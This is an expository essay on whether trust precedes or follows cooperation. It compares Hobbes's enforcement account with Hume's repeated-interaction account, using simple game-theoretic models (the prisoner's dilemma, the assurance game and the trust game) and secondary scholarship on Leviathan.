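# Does trust come before cooperation or result from it? Enforcement accounts and repeated-interaction accounts

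## What are trust and cooperation, and what would it mean for one to come first?

Philosophers, economists and sociologists disagree about how trust and cooperation depend on each other. Some hold that people cooperate only once they have reason to trust one another. Others hold that people cooperate because it is in their interest, and come to trust one another as a result.

A trade between two strangers illustrates the problem. A miller has flour to spare and needs a cart. A carpenter from another town can build one, but the work takes a month and he needs the flour to live on in the meantime. If she hands over the flour now and he delivers the cart later, both end up better off. But she knows that once he has the flour, he could leave with it. She might still hand it over because a magistrate would punish him for cheating, or because he will want flour again next year. Enforcement accounts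 centre on the first reason, and repeated-interaction accounts on the second.

### Cooperation, trust and trustworthiness

Cooperation means accepting some sacrifice or risk to act in a way that leaves all parties better off than if none of them acted that way. It is behaviour, so an observer can see it without knowing what anyone thinks. Trust is the willingness to rely on an agent who could harm the truster, based on how the truster expects that agent to act. Trustworthiness is the trusted agent's disposition or incentive to do what others rely on it to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* also treats trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property.

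Trust, trustworthiness and cooperation can each occur without the others. Suppose a garrison commander threatens to take the miller's mill unless she supplies the flour, and threatens the carpenter in the same way. Both deliver and both gain, yet neither has shown any willingness to rely on the other. Nickel and Vaesen (2012), in *Risk and Trust*, accordingly do not count reliance as trust if it comes only from coercion or a lack of alternatives. Without the commander, if the miller hands over her flour and never sees the carpenter again, she trusted a man who was not trustworthy. If she sends him away when he would have built the cart, he was trustworthy but she did not trust him.

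### Four conceptions of trust

That definition is broad because scholars mean different things by the word. The simplest view treats trust as a bet. In a much-quoted definition from 1988, the sociologist Diego Gambetta says that to trust someone is to think the probability of his acting helpfully, or at least harmlessly, is "high enough for us to consider engaging in some form of cooperation" (quoted in James 2001, *The Trust Paradox*). James Coleman, another sociologist, also treated the decision to trust as weighing what one stands to gain and lose by what the other person does. This view explains why trust gets harder to justify as the stakes rise. Nickel and Vaesen imagine the organiser of a protest group under a repressive government deciding whether to admit a man called Ron. If Ron informs on her, she goes to prison, so she needs much better evidence about him than the secretary of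 a chess club would need.

The economist Oliver Williamson argued that if trust is only a probability that enters a decision, as the betting view holds, then the word adds nothing and "calculative trust" is a contradiction in terms. He would have kept the word for family, friends and lovers. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, agree that the word would be redundant if trust were only a probability, but deny that it is. They point out that the probability comes from beliefs about the other person's competence, willingness and character. In their example, an anxious father asks his son what the young man walking his daughter home is like, rather than asking for the odds of an assault. The beliefs also affect which precautions make sense. A carpenter who may fail for lack of skill calls for different precautions from one who may fail out of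 dishonesty, even if the odds of failure are the same.

Russell Hardin, a political theorist, also treated trust as a calculation but narrowed its grounds. For him, the miller trusts the carpenter when she believes that he has reasons of his own to take her interests into account, most often because he wants to go on dealing with her. Hardin called this encapsulated interest. He also insisted that trust has three parts: A trusts B to do X. Cook, in *Trust in Society*, illustrates the point with someone who would trust a friend with her money, her mail and her cat, but not with her car or her child. Of all the conceptions, Hardin's is closest to the repeated-interaction account, because the prospect of further dealings gives B his reason.

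But it would count some people as trustworthy who don't seem to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an employer who treats the women on his staff well because he wants to keep them near him for his sexual daydreams. He has a stake in the relationship and behaves reliably, but the women would hardly call him trustworthy if they knew his motive.

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann saw trust as an alternative to calculation. In *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust*, Luhmann (2000) distinguishes it from what he calls confidence, which people show when they leave home each morning without a weapon and never consider doing otherwise. People show trust when they could avoid a risk by giving up an advantage but take the risk anyway, as parents do when they hire a babysitter. If things go wrong, people who had confidence blame something outside themselves, whereas those who trusted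 regret their own choice.

Nickel and Vaesen include in this family the view that trusting means living as if certain possible outcomes will not occur. They cite the political scientist Eric Uslaner's example of a fruit seller who leaves the stand unattended and expects passers-by to pay. They also report a serious objection from the philosopher Pamela Hieronymi, who argues that trusting someone means having settled whether that person is trustworthy. Someone who knows of grave risks and has not ruled them out has not settled this, however boldly they act.

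The philosopher Annette Baier treated trust as a moral matter, distinct from mere reliance. Someone who relies on an alarm clock is disappointed when it breaks, but does not feel betrayed. In Baier's view, the miller who trusts the carpenter counts on his goodwill and thinks he would wrong the miller by keeping the flour. Critics reply that people trust strangers without supposing that the strangers feel any goodwill towards them. Counting on someone's goodwill is also not enough for trust, since a confidence trickster counts on his victim's goodwill without trusting him.

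A case from Nickel and Vaesen shows how these conceptions differ. A client hires a company to dredge a harbour. She studies every job the company has done, masters the engineering, takes out insurance and plans how to monitor the work. On the betting view, she now has perfect grounds for trust. Luhmann or Baier would say that, because of these precautions, she hardly needs to trust the company.

Whether a magistrate can produce the miller's trust in the carpenter depends on the same disagreement. A magistrate who catches and punishes every cheat can produce it if trust is any confident expectation that the carpenter will deliver. But if trust requires exposure to the carpenter's free choice, such a magistrate removes the occasion for it. The miller then has confidence in the magistrate, and Luhmann treats confidence in a system as a different attitude from trust in a partner. *Terms of trust*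 draws the same distinction between two ways of dealing with the "trust gap". Prudential reasons narrow the gap by making the risk less worrying, while empathy or fairness bridges it without changing the risk, and the paper counts only bridging as trust.

### Three games and a threshold

Game theorists study such situations with small models that assign each player a payoff for every outcome, with higher numbers being better. In the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. One player's payoffs are as follows, and the other's mirror them.

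| Outcome for the player | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Defects while the other cooperates | 5 | 3 |
| Both cooperate | 4 | 4 |
| Both defect | 2 | 2 |
| Cooperates while the other defects | 0 | 0 |

The games differ in a single number. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player does better by defecting whatever the other does, getting 5 instead of 4 if the other cooperates and 2 instead of 0 if the other defects. Both therefore defect and get 2, though both would get 4 by cooperating. In the assurance game, also called the stag hunt, defecting against a cooperator no longer gives the higher payoff, so each player's best reply is to do what the other does. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, meaning that neither player gains by changing strategy alone.

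In the assurance game, whether a player should cooperate depends on the probability p that the other player will. Cooperating brings 4p on average, and defecting brings 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Cooperating is the better choice when 4p exceeds p + 2, which happens when p exceeds 2/3. This figure is the trust threshold, written p\*. Two players who are each 60 per cent sure that the other will cooperate will both defect, even though neither wants to exploit the other.

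The same calculation gives a different result in the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperating still brings 4p, but defecting brings 5p + 2(1 − p), or 3p + 2. Cooperating is better only if p exceeds 2, which is impossible for a probability. Even a player who is certain that the other will cooperate gets 5 by defecting and 4 by cooperating. When the game is played once and the payoffs include everything the players care about, confidence in the other person doesn't change which choice is better.

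The trust game, as the economist David Kreps formulated it in 1990, fits the miller and the carpenter best because one player moves first. If the miller refuses to deal, both get 0. If she hands over the flour and he honours the bargain, both get 10. If he abuses her trust, he gets 15 and she loses 5. Her expected payoff from trusting is 10p − 5(1 − p), where p is the probability she assigns to his honouring the bargain, so trusting has a positive expected payoff when p exceeds 1/3. But once the carpenter has the flour, he gets 15 by abusing her trust and only 10 by honouring the bargain. If the miller knows his payoffs and believes that he cares about nothing else, she must set p at zero, and the trade never happens. The threshold of 1/3 is how confident she needs to be, but it doesn't explain where that confidence could come from.

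Each of these thresholds is p\* = L/(L + G), where, compared with the safer choice, L is what a player loses if the other lets her down and G is what she gains if the other comes through. James, whose version of the trust game has both players move at once, adds the cost of checking on the partner. With Kreps's payoffs, a monitoring cost of 2 raises the miller's threshold from 5/15 to 7/15, so watching the carpenter leaves her worse off unless it also changes what he does.

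The rule also bears on a dispute about how to define trust. Luhmann, following the psychologist Morton Deutsch, held that trust is possible only where the damage may exceed the advantage, because anything less is ordinary calculation. In the notation above, L must exceed G, so p\* must exceed one half. The assurance game meets this condition, but Kreps's trust game does not. Castelfranchi and Falcone call Deutsch's restriction arbitrary, since larger risks need more trust and smaller ones less. The rule supports their view, because p\* rises smoothly with the possible loss, with no break at one half.

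### Do incentives leave anything for trust to do?

James surveys the ways economists have tried to make cooperation possible in games like these. They give the players a preference for honesty or a capacity for guilt, add a contract that a third party enforces or social penalties such as ostracism, or let the players meet again. Each change gives the second player a reason to honour the first player's trust. James sees a paradox in this, since if the miller relies on the carpenter because he has an incentive to deliver, she is no longer open to the exploitation that made her reliance a matter of trust.

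People usually raise this objection against courts and contracts, but it applies equally to repeated dealings. A carpenter who delivers because he wants next year's flour is responding to an incentive, and so is one who fears the magistrate. Neither account can claim to describe genuine trust merely because the other depends on incentives.

James responds by separating trust as prudence, which rests on the other person's incentives, from trust as hope, which goes ahead without them. He says hope cannot be rationally justified, but that seems too quick. Parents sometimes lend a teenager the car while half expecting trouble, because they think being trusted may make the teenager more responsible, and that is not irrational. James also cites an experiment by Craig Parks and Lorne Hulbert (1995) that measured the role of vulnerability. People with high general trust cooperated more than people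 with low general trust only when a cooperator could come away with nothing. When that risk was removed, the two groups cooperated at the same rate.

How much the paradox matters depends on how complete the incentives are, and we can work this out exactly in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose an enforcer takes s points from anyone who defects, whatever the other player did. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 5 − s points, and mutual defection earns each player 2 − s.

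If s is less than 1, the game remains a prisoner's dilemma, and no amount of trust makes cooperating the better choice. If s is more than 2, cooperating is better whatever the other player does, so trust is unnecessary. Between those values, the penalty produces an assurance game, in which cooperating is better only if the other player's probability of cooperating is above 2 − s. With a penalty of 1.5, each player needs to think the other more likely than not to cooperate. In this range, enforcement lowers the confidence people need in each other but doesn't give them that confidence. James finds something similar in his own game, where mutual distrust remains an equilibrium even after the players have signed an enforceable contract. His paradox applies fully only to enforcement so severe and certain that nobody has to form a view of anyone else.

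### Three senses of "first"

The claim that trust comes before cooperation can mean that trust occurs earlier, that cooperation logically requires trust, or that trust helps cause cooperation. Evidence on one of these does not necessarily settle the others.

Order in time is the easiest kind of priority to observe, but it proves the least. Two towns might trade for twenty years before their people say they trust one another. This would not show that trade produced the trust, since a court founded before the trade began could explain both.

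The claim that cooperation requires trust is stronger, and one clear counterexample defeats it, such as the commander who forces both sides to deliver. The converse claim, that trust requires a history of cooperation, fails if even one miller willingly hands flour to a man she has never met. Whether cooperation requires trust also depends on what trust means. If it means only a sufficient expectation, rational players in the assurance game never cooperate without it, because cooperating is worthwhile only when p is above 2/3, but they can cooperate without trust if it means reliance on goodwill.

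Trust has a causal influence on cooperation if changing trust, while everything else stays the same, changes cooperation, and likewise in the other direction. A cause need not be a necessary condition. Smoking causes lung cancer, but some people who never smoked get it. In the assurance game, raising a player's p from 0.5 to 0.8 switches her choice from defecting to cooperating. In a single prisoner's dilemma, the same change doesn't affect her choice. Whether trust produces cooperation therefore depends partly on the situation. Trust and cooperation can also influence each other over time, as when a kept bargain raises p for the next one.

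Testing whether trust causes cooperation requires a measure of trust other than cooperation. The political scientist Jack Knight, in a chapter that Cook summarises, warns that treating the two as the same thing makes the claim "trust produces cooperation" vacuous. Nickel and Vaesen describe a line of research that infers trust directly from cooperative moves in prisoner's dilemmas, on the ground that a player would cooperate only if she expected the other to do so. The threshold calculation shows that this inference is weak. In a single round, a player scores more by defecting, whatever she expects the other to do, so someone who cooperates must care about something besides her own points.

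### The two accounts

On the enforcement account, which goes back to the seventeenth-century English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, the carpenter's promise gives the miller no good reason to deliver her flour until some power is ready to punish him for breaking it. That power is a central enforcer, a single body that can detect and punish broken agreements among everyone concerned. Its penalties change what the carpenter stands to gain by cheating, so the miller has grounds to expect him to keep his promise, and that expectation leads her to hand over the flour. Trust comes before cooperation here and helps to cause it, but the enforcer causes the trust. Nickel and Vaesen read Hobbes as using "trust" to mean rational confidence secured in this way, so the account needs the broad sense of the word. Lasting cooperation among people with no such enforcer would count heavily against the account.

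The repeated-interaction account runs from the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume to modern game theory. It holds that the miller and the carpenter can cooperate without a magistrate as long as each expects to deal with the other again. The carpenter delivers because years of flour are worth more to him than one stolen sack. The miller sees him deliver, expects the same next time, and may risk a larger trade. Trust grows out of this record of cooperation and then supports further cooperation. Evidence that cooperation broke down wherever people lacked an enforcer, however often they met, would count against this account. The account also has to explain the first delivery, which the miller must make before there is any record to go on.

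## Why did Hobbes think that trust needs a power that punishes?

Hobbes published *Leviathan* in 1651, after living through the English Civil War. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy* explains that he had concluded that almost any government is better than a civil war. To show why, he asked how people would live without a government. Later writers call this condition the state of nature, and Hobbes's claim about trust comes from his account of what would go wrong in it.

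### From equality to war

Hobbes begins the argument in chapter 13, titled *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery* in the Standard Ebooks edition. His first premise is that people are roughly equal in their ability to kill each other, since even the weakest person can kill the strongest by a secret plot or by joining with others who feel threatened. This equality gives everyone a similar hope of getting what they want. When two people want something they cannot both have, they become enemies, and each tries to destroy or subdue the other.

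Competition leads to distrust, which Hobbes calls diffidence. Someone who plants a field and builds a house must expect others to join forces and take the crop, and perhaps the owner's life or liberty. Whoever takes the field faces the same danger from the next invader. Hobbes concludes that the most reasonable defence is "anticipation", or overpowering others by force or trickery before they can become a threat. Because some people enjoy conquest and carry it further than their safety requires, even those who would happily stay within modest bounds cannot survive for long by defence alone. Hobbes adds glory as a third cause of quarrel, since people will fight over a word or a smile that seems to slight them.

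Hobbes calls life without a common power a war of everyone against everyone. By war he means a known readiness to fight, with no assurance to the contrary, even when nobody is fighting, just as bad weather is a tendency to rain over many days. While this war lasts, nobody farms or builds, because nobody can count on keeping the proceeds. He asks doubters to consider that they themselves lock their doors at night, and their chests against their own servants, even though they have laws and armed officers to protect them.

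Eggers (2011), in *Hobbes and game theory revisited*, argues that all of this requires only a partial scarcity of goods, in some places or at some times. People don't have to be cruel or irrational. If two people each need the same food to survive, one person's gain is the other's loss, and they can't cooperate. Even occasional encounters like this are enough to make people wary in all their other dealings. Fear can also make the scarcity worse, since people who expect to lose a harvest have less reason to grow one.

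The weakest step in Hobbes's argument is the advice to strike first. Kavka objected that someone who attacks first shows that she is especially dangerous, which gives others reason to make her their first target (Moehler 2009, *Why Hobbes' State of Nature is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game*). The objection has force wherever the victim's neighbours can join together against an attacker, and Hobbes assumes they can when he argues that people are equal.

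### Why the first performer has no assurance

In chapter 14, *Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts*, Hobbes argues that it is rational for people to seek peace by giving up their right to take whatever they like. But this holds only if others do the same, because anyone who gave up the right alone would become prey to the rest.

When people transfer rights to each other, they make a contract. A cash sale is completed at once. But if one party delivers now and the other is to perform later, the second party must "in the meantime be trusted", and Hobbes calls the agreement a covenant. For example, a miller and a carpenter make a covenant when the miller hands over flour in exchange for a cart that the carpenter will build next month.

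Suppose a miller and a carpenter have agreed on a trade, but neither has delivered anything yet. Hobbes says that in the state of nature any reasonable suspicion makes such a covenant void, because whoever performs first "has no assurance the other will perform after". He thinks words are too weak to restrain ambition, greed and anger. Pride in keeping one's word might strengthen a promise, but he thinks it is too rare to count on, especially among people who pursue wealth or power, which leaves fear. If the carpenter has nothing to fear from breaking the agreement, a miller who delivers first puts herself in an enemy's hands, and she cannot have a duty to do that.

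Once a common power has enough force to compel performance, her suspicion is no longer reasonable, so it no longer excuses her and she must deliver. In chapter 15, *Of Other Laws of Nature*, Hobbes says people must face a punishment "greater than the benefit they expect by the breach of their covenant". In chapter 17, *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Commonwealth*, he adds that if the power is too weak to make people secure, they may still rely on their own strength.

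In chapter 14 of Leviathan, Hobbes says that some covenants bind even in the state of nature. A prisoner of war whose captor frees him on a promise of ransom must pay, because he has already received his life. A carpenter who promised a miller a cart in return for flour, and has eaten the flour, likewise owes her the cart. But before she delivers the flour, she has no good reason to think that he will build it.

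Hobbes adds that a suspicion can void a covenant only if it arises from something new, since a fear that didn't stop someone from promising shouldn't stop her from performing. This qualification fits badly with the rest of his argument, because the miller already knew about the general danger of the state of nature when she agreed. On a strict reading, she could refuse to perform only if she saw a new sign that the carpenter meant to cheat, and many more covenants would survive without a sovereign than Hobbes's conclusion suggests.

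Hobbes also argues that people cannot keep the peace without a single power over them. In chapter 17 he says that a small band offers no security, because a few extra enemies are enough to defeat it, while a large crowd will quarrel if all its members follow their own judgement. He argues that if a great multitude could observe justice with no common power, then all mankind could, and nobody would need government, which he took to be plainly false. Hume later argued that people who expect to need each other again can keep many agreements without being forced to.

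### Hobbes's reply to the Foole

In chapter 15 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes imagines a "Foole" who says that there is no justice and that it is not against reason for someone to break a covenant when doing so benefits him. Once the carpenter has his flour, he might reason the same way.

Hobbes confines his answer to cases where the other party has already performed, or where some power will make that party perform. He first argues that we should judge an action by what a person could foresee, so a reckless act that happens to turn out well was still reckless. He then points out that nobody in a state of war can survive by his own strength, so everyone needs allies. Someone who breaks his covenant shows that he thinks it reasonable to deceive those who help him. A group that unites for defence will take him in or keep him only if its members misjudge him, and he cannot reasonably stake his life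 on their mistakes.

In this argument, possible allies, rather than a magistrate, punish the covenant-breaker by excluding him because of what they have learned about him. Hobbes made this reputation argument in the same book in which he called covenants without the sword mere words. E-International Relations' *The Enduring Importance of Hobbes in the Study of IR* reads the passage as evidence that he saw ample room for covenants without a Leviathan to impose order.

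The usual objection concerns secret breaches. Kavka, quoted in Robson's *Two Psychological Defenses of Hobbes's Claim Against the "Fool"* (2015), wrote that breaking a covenant is rational if the gain is large enough and the chance of discovery small enough. In Kreps's trust game, the carpenter gains 5 by keeping the flour and building nothing. If he would lose 100 by being excluded, he still gains on average by cheating whenever the chance of discovery is below 5 per cent.

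Kinch Hoekstra replies that Hobbes was mainly answering the Foole who openly announces his policy of deception. Peter Hayes responds that only the Foole who keeps quiet about it is worth arguing against. The text partly supports Hoekstra, since Hobbes speaks of a man who "declares" that he thinks deception reasonable. But Hobbes also treats breaking a covenant as such a declaration, which assumes that people find out about the breach.

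Robson agrees with Hayes about which Foole matters and tries to rescue Hobbes's conclusion with psychology, arguing that a secret cheat suffers guilt. If the cheat hardens himself against it, he will cheat more often and run a greater risk of discovery. He may also come to hold an unbearably bleak view of how far he can trust others. Neither prospect will deter a person who feels little guilt and already expects the worst of people. Exclusion also deters only people who have a future to lose, and Robson concedes that a man with three months to live might cheat without being foolish.

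If Hobbes's reply succeeds, it creates a problem for his main argument. A carpenter who fears exclusion has a good reason to build the cart, and a miller who knows this has some of the assurance that Hobbes said she lacked. Hobbes can answer that the miller needs to know what the carpenter will do, and the reply shows only what it is reasonable for him to do. People often let greed or anger overcome their reason, and a prompt, visible punishment may restrain a man who would ignore the distant loss of his allies. This answer is sensible, but it makes the need for a sovereign depend on how well reputation works. Moehler cites Peter Vanderschraaf's work in support of Hobbes's reply, on the condition that everyone knows everyone else's past behaviour, which is a strong assumption to make about strangers.

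### Trust between ruler and subject

Trust is part of Hobbes's definition of a covenant, so Baumgold (2013), in *"Trust" in Hobbes's Political Thought*, finds it odd that readers usually associate trust with John Locke instead. In his earlier book *De Cive*, Hobbes wrote, "Where's no trust, there can be no Contract."

Baumgold's main evidence comes from Hobbes's account of conquest. A victor may keep a captive in chains, or let him move freely if he promises not to run away or harm his master. Hobbes calls the man in chains a slave and says he owes his master nothing. The man at liberty is a servant, and his covenant binds him because his master has trusted him. The master gives protection in exchange for service and obedience, and the relationship includes checks on each side's performance. Baumgold thinks Hobbes saw the relation between a sovereign and his subjects in the same way. Eva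 Odzuck also wrote a chapter on the subject, *Trust in Thomas Hobbes' political philosophy* (2017), in a volume on trust and happiness in the history of political thought.

In *Hobbes, Locke, and Hume on Trust and the Education of the Passions*, Anderson describes Hobbes as arguing for the "essential fatuousness of interpersonal trust" where no unlimited authority enforces contracts. On Anderson's reading, the state of nature also damages people's characters. Scarcity and insecurity make people despairing and quick to take offence, so they become less trustworthy than a calculation of their interests would suggest.

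The two views are compatible because they concern different relationships. Anderson writes about equals such as the miller and the carpenter, whose trust in each other depends on the sovereign. Baumgold writes about the relationship between the sovereign and the people he rules, where no third party stands above both sides. A master who unchains a captive has to trust him before they have any covenant, although the master keeps his weapons.

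### Is temptation or distrust the obstacle?

Since the 1960s, philosophers have tried to restate Hobbes's argument as a game. They disagree about whether people in the state of nature attack because they would gain by it or because they fear what others will do.

John Rawls called the state of nature the "classical example" of the prisoner's dilemma, and David Gauthier agreed, as Schaefer and Sohn (2021) report in *Unravelling into war*. On this reading, temptation prevents cooperation, because each person would attack a neighbour even if he knew that the neighbour was peaceful. But Hobbes says that some people would be glad to live within modest bounds, and he makes fear a central cause of war, whereas fear makes no difference to the best choice in a one-off prisoner's dilemma.

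Kavka and Jean Hampton proposed a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which leaves room for reputation. If everyone knows which round is the last and reasons perfectly, they defect throughout, as in a single game. If there is no fixed end, far-sighted players can cooperate, and Hobbes loses his argument for a sovereign. Hampton therefore argued that temptation prevents cooperation only among short-sighted people, who mistake a long series of dealings for a single encounter. Moehler grants that some people are short-sighted, but argues that the far-sighted would also hold back from cooperating, because they can't be sure what others will do.

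Moehler prefers the assurance game, in which each player wants to cooperate if the other does. He points out that Hobbes has separate laws of nature for laying down one's rights when others are willing and for keeping covenants. In Moehler's view, getting people to keep covenants becomes a problem only after society exists, and before that the only obstacle is distrust. With his payoffs, a player should cooperate only if the chance that the other will cooperate is above 2/3, the same threshold as in the assurance game described earlier.

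Schaefer and Sohn object that the assurance game cannot show that war must follow, because mutual cooperation is also an equilibrium. People who could talk to each other, or act one after the other, would have a good chance of reaching it. Eggers suggests that war could still follow because people may choose the action with the least bad worst case when the worst outcome is death or subjection. In the assurance game above, cooperating risks a payoff of 0, while defecting guarantees at least 2. A player who follows this rule defects even if she is 99 per cent sure that her partner will cooperate. The rule produces war, but it also means that no evidence short of certainty could lead her to trust anyone.

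Graham Dodds and David Shoemaker, whose view Eggers develops, argue that no single game is enough to model the conflict Hobbes describes. Hobbes describes moderates, who want security, and dominators, who enjoy conquest. Two dominators face a prisoner's dilemma, and two moderates face an assurance game. When a moderate meets a dominator, they play a mixture of the two games called the assurance dilemma. The dominator gets 5 by attacking a peaceful partner and 4 from mutual peace, so he attacks. A moderate who recognises him attacks too, in self-defence, because she gets 2 if she attacks and 0 if she stays peaceful.

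Usually, though, she won't know whether she has met a moderate or a dominator. Chung (2015), in *Hobbes's State of Nature*, makes this uncertainty the cause of war and shows that universal conflict can break out even when most people would strictly prefer peace. The trust threshold helps explain how. If more than a third of strangers are dominators, a moderate can't be more than 2/3 confident that the next one will cooperate, so she defects. The threshold rises with the harm that misplaced trust would do her. If she loses 99 by trusting the wrong person and gains 1 by trusting the right one, she needs to be more than 99 per cent sure, and two dominators in a hundred are enough to stop her cooperating.

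Schaefer and Sohn find Chung's result too dependent on its assumptions. It needs either a substantial share of dominators or people who place an arbitrarily high value on their own lives. But Hobbes says that the pains of life can lead people to count death among the goods, and people who valued their lives without limit would not take the slightest risk for anyone else.

In their own model, people differ in how much they care about having more than others, and nobody is sure how much anyone else cares. Trust then breaks down step by step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 per cent of a population always defect, another 20 per cent cooperate only if they are at least 85 per cent sure that their partner will, and the rest need to be more than two thirds sure. Because the first group always defects, nobody can be more than 80 per cent sure that a stranger will cooperate, so the second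 group defects too. That leaves at most 60 per cent cooperating, which is too few for the rest, so everyone ends up defecting, even though 80 per cent of them would have preferred mutual cooperation.

The mixed readings fit chapter 13 best because Hobbes describes both kinds of people there. But he establishes the need for anticipation before he mentions anyone who enjoys conquest, and he introduces such people with the word "also". Distrust is therefore his main obstacle, and some people really are tempted, which makes it worse. An enforcer has to restrain those people, and the others have to know that it does.

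### How much punishment is enough?

As calculated earlier, a penalty of between 1 and 2 points on every defector turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. The limits are the 1 point a player gains by exploiting a cooperator and the 2 points a player saves by defecting against another defector. If a defector expects a penalty f between these limits, the trust threshold is 2 − f.

| Expected sanction f | Defecting against a cooperator (cooperating brings 4) | Defecting against a defector (cooperating brings 0) | Confidence needed to cooperate |
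|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | None is enough |
| 1.2 | 3.8 | 0.8 | Above 80% |
| 1.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | Above 50% |
| 1.8 | 3.2 | 0.2 | Above 20% |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 | None is needed |

A sanction between 1 and 2 removes the temptation but leaves the fear, so it helps only those who are confident enough in their partners. It does not help someone who looks only at the worst case, as Eggers suggests people in the state of nature would.

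Hobbes's rule that the punishment should exceed the benefit of the breach requires f to be above 1. If both players act at the same time, a sanction of 1.2 satisfies the rule, but each player still needs to be more than 80 per cent sure that the other will cooperate. The rule works much better when one party performs first, as is usual in Hobbes's covenants. A second player who has seen the first cooperate gets 4 by cooperating and 5 − f by defecting, so any sanction above 1 is enough to make him perform. If the first player knows this, she cooperates too, because she expects to get 4 by cooperating and less than 3 by defecting. She no longer has to fear that he will defect at the same moment, but she still needs to know that he expects the sanction and will respond to it sensibly.

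### How could people create the enforcer?

Hobbes says that people found a state by a covenant in which each agrees with every other to give up his right to govern himself to one man or assembly, provided that the others do so too. But he also says that such covenants are void until a common power exists. It is hard to see how people would get a sovereign unless they can keep this covenant without one, and if they can, they may not need a sovereign.

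Eggers denies that Hobbes has to solve this problem. Hobbes was trying to persuade people who already live under a government that they have reason to obey it, and the case for obedience gets stronger if nobody could escape from the state of nature. This is a fair defence of Hobbes's politics, but it doesn't help the claim that enforcement comes before trust, because it doesn't explain how enforcers come about.

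Hampton answered that people can create a sovereign by convention, without relying on a promise. Suppose the miller would rather obey one candidate and the carpenter another, but both would rather share a ruler than have none. Each gets 3 if both obey his or her favourite, 2 if both obey the other's, and 0 if they obey different people. If the miller expects the carpenter to obey his own favourite, she gets 2 by obeying that candidate too, but 0 by obeying hers. Once everyone obeys the same ruler, nobody gains by obeying a different one, so they need no enforcer to keep them to the convention. Moehler notes that Kavka also relied on a coordination game, one with two stages, though his account departs somewhat from Hobbes's text.

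This removes the temptation to cheat, but people still need confidence in what others will do. Suppose the carpenter obeys his favourite with probability p and otherwise obeys the miller's. Obeying his favourite then brings the miller 2p on average, and obeying her own brings her 3(1 − p), so she should obey his only if p is above 3/5. So even on Hampton's account, people must form expectations about one another before any enforcer exists to support those expectations.

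Anderson finds another answer in Hobbes's remarks on oaths. Before there is a state, people can at least make each other swear by the God they fear, and Anderson thinks this fear holds the founding contract together. But Hobbes says in chapter 14 that people commonly fear other men more than they fear God, and that an oath adds nothing to an obligation.

Conquest avoids the problem more directly. In chapter 17, Hobbes says that a man can gain sovereignty by defeating his enemies and sparing their lives if they promise to obey. The victor already has the power to punish anyone who breaks the promise. Eggers notes that Hobbes thought most states began this way. Hobbes considered a government founded on conquest as legitimate as one founded by agreement.

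But a conqueror needs an army, and his first followers cooperated with him and with one another before he had the power to force them all, perhaps because they hoped for plunder or feared a common enemy. Hobbes's reply to the Foole assumes that such groups exist. Conquest can explain how enforcement spreads across a country, but not why the first soldiers cooperated.

### Who makes the enforcer reliable?

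The number f used so far is the size of the sanction multiplied by the probability that the enforcer applies it. Suppose the legal penalty for cheating is 3 points. If the magistrate punishes half of all cheats, f is 1.5, and each player needs to be more than 50 per cent sure of the other. If he starts taking bribes and punishes only three in ten, f falls to 0.9, and defecting is dominant again although the law hasn't changed. Raising the penalty to 10 would bring f up to 3 if he still punished three in ten. But a cheat who stands to lose 10 will pay a larger bribe to avoid it.

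Moehler works through a similar case in which the sanction is death. A free rider gets 6 if nobody catches him and −2 if the sovereign catches and kills him. If he puts the chance of being caught at 3/8, he expects 3 on average from cheating, less than the 4 he would get by cooperating with a cooperator. With these payoffs, any perceived chance above 1/4 would remove the temptation to cheat. Deterrence therefore depends on how diligent people believe the sovereign to be.

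The economist Partha Dasgupta observes in *Trust as a Commodity* that economists usually take trust for granted, although it is central to all transactions. In a model of enforcement, trust is easiest to overlook in the term f. The miller can rely on the carpenter because the carpenter expects the magistrate to punish him if he cheats, so her trust in the carpenter rests on trust in the enforcing agency. If the magistrate loses his reputation for honesty, she has reason to stop dealing with the carpenter, even though the carpenter hasn't changed.

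A higher court could punish a corrupt magistrate, but then someone must watch the higher court. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Hobbes used this regress to argue for absolute power. An authority that can overrule the sovereign either has limits that someone else must enforce, or has none and is the real sovereign. Hobbes therefore ends the regress with a ruler whom nobody can lawfully punish. The subjects make the founding covenant with one another, not with the ruler, so he cannot break it.

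This leaves the subjects relying on a very powerful agent with no coercive power above it, the kind of reliance that Hobbes said was unreasonable between the miller and the carpenter. Baumgold finds Hobbes's answer in the exchange of protection for obedience. Subjects owe obedience only while the sovereign protects them, and they may transfer their allegiance if the regime fails. A ruler who wants to keep his subjects therefore has a reason to go on protecting them, just as a carpenter who wants next year's flour has a reason to keep his agreement with the miller.

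Hobbes's critics saw a danger in letting all subjects judge for themselves whether they have enough protection, since such subjects seem never to have left the state of nature. Bishop Bramhall, a contemporary, called *Leviathan* a "Rebell's Catechism". Hobbes hoped that teaching would help. Anderson points out that he gave the sovereign a duty to teach people why they should obey, because subjects who don't understand this will see punishment as hostility and resist it once they feel strong enough. The same holds for the officers who carry out the punishments. A sovereign can order the other officers to arrest one who disobeys, but if most of them stop obeying, he has nobody to arrest them.

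## How can repeated dealings sustain cooperation without an enforcer?

Hobbes's regress of enforcers never starts if the people who make an agreement can punish each other for breaking it. David Hume described how they might do so in "Of the Obligation of Promises", a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature*. In his example, two neighbours grow corn, and one field ripens a day before the other. Both would gain by harvesting the two fields together. But they feel no kindness for each other, and the one whose corn ripens later expects that if he helps today, his neighbour won't help tomorrow. So he stays at home, his neighbour does the same to him, and both lose their harvests "for want of mutual confidence and security".

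Hume was nearly as pessimistic as Hobbes about people's motives. He thought that gratitude gives little security and that nobody could cure human selfishness. His solution works even if the farmers stay selfish, as long as they expect to need each other at later harvests. The one who has already had help returns it, because he foresees that he will otherwise get none next time. The other farmer foresees this too, so he is willing to help first.

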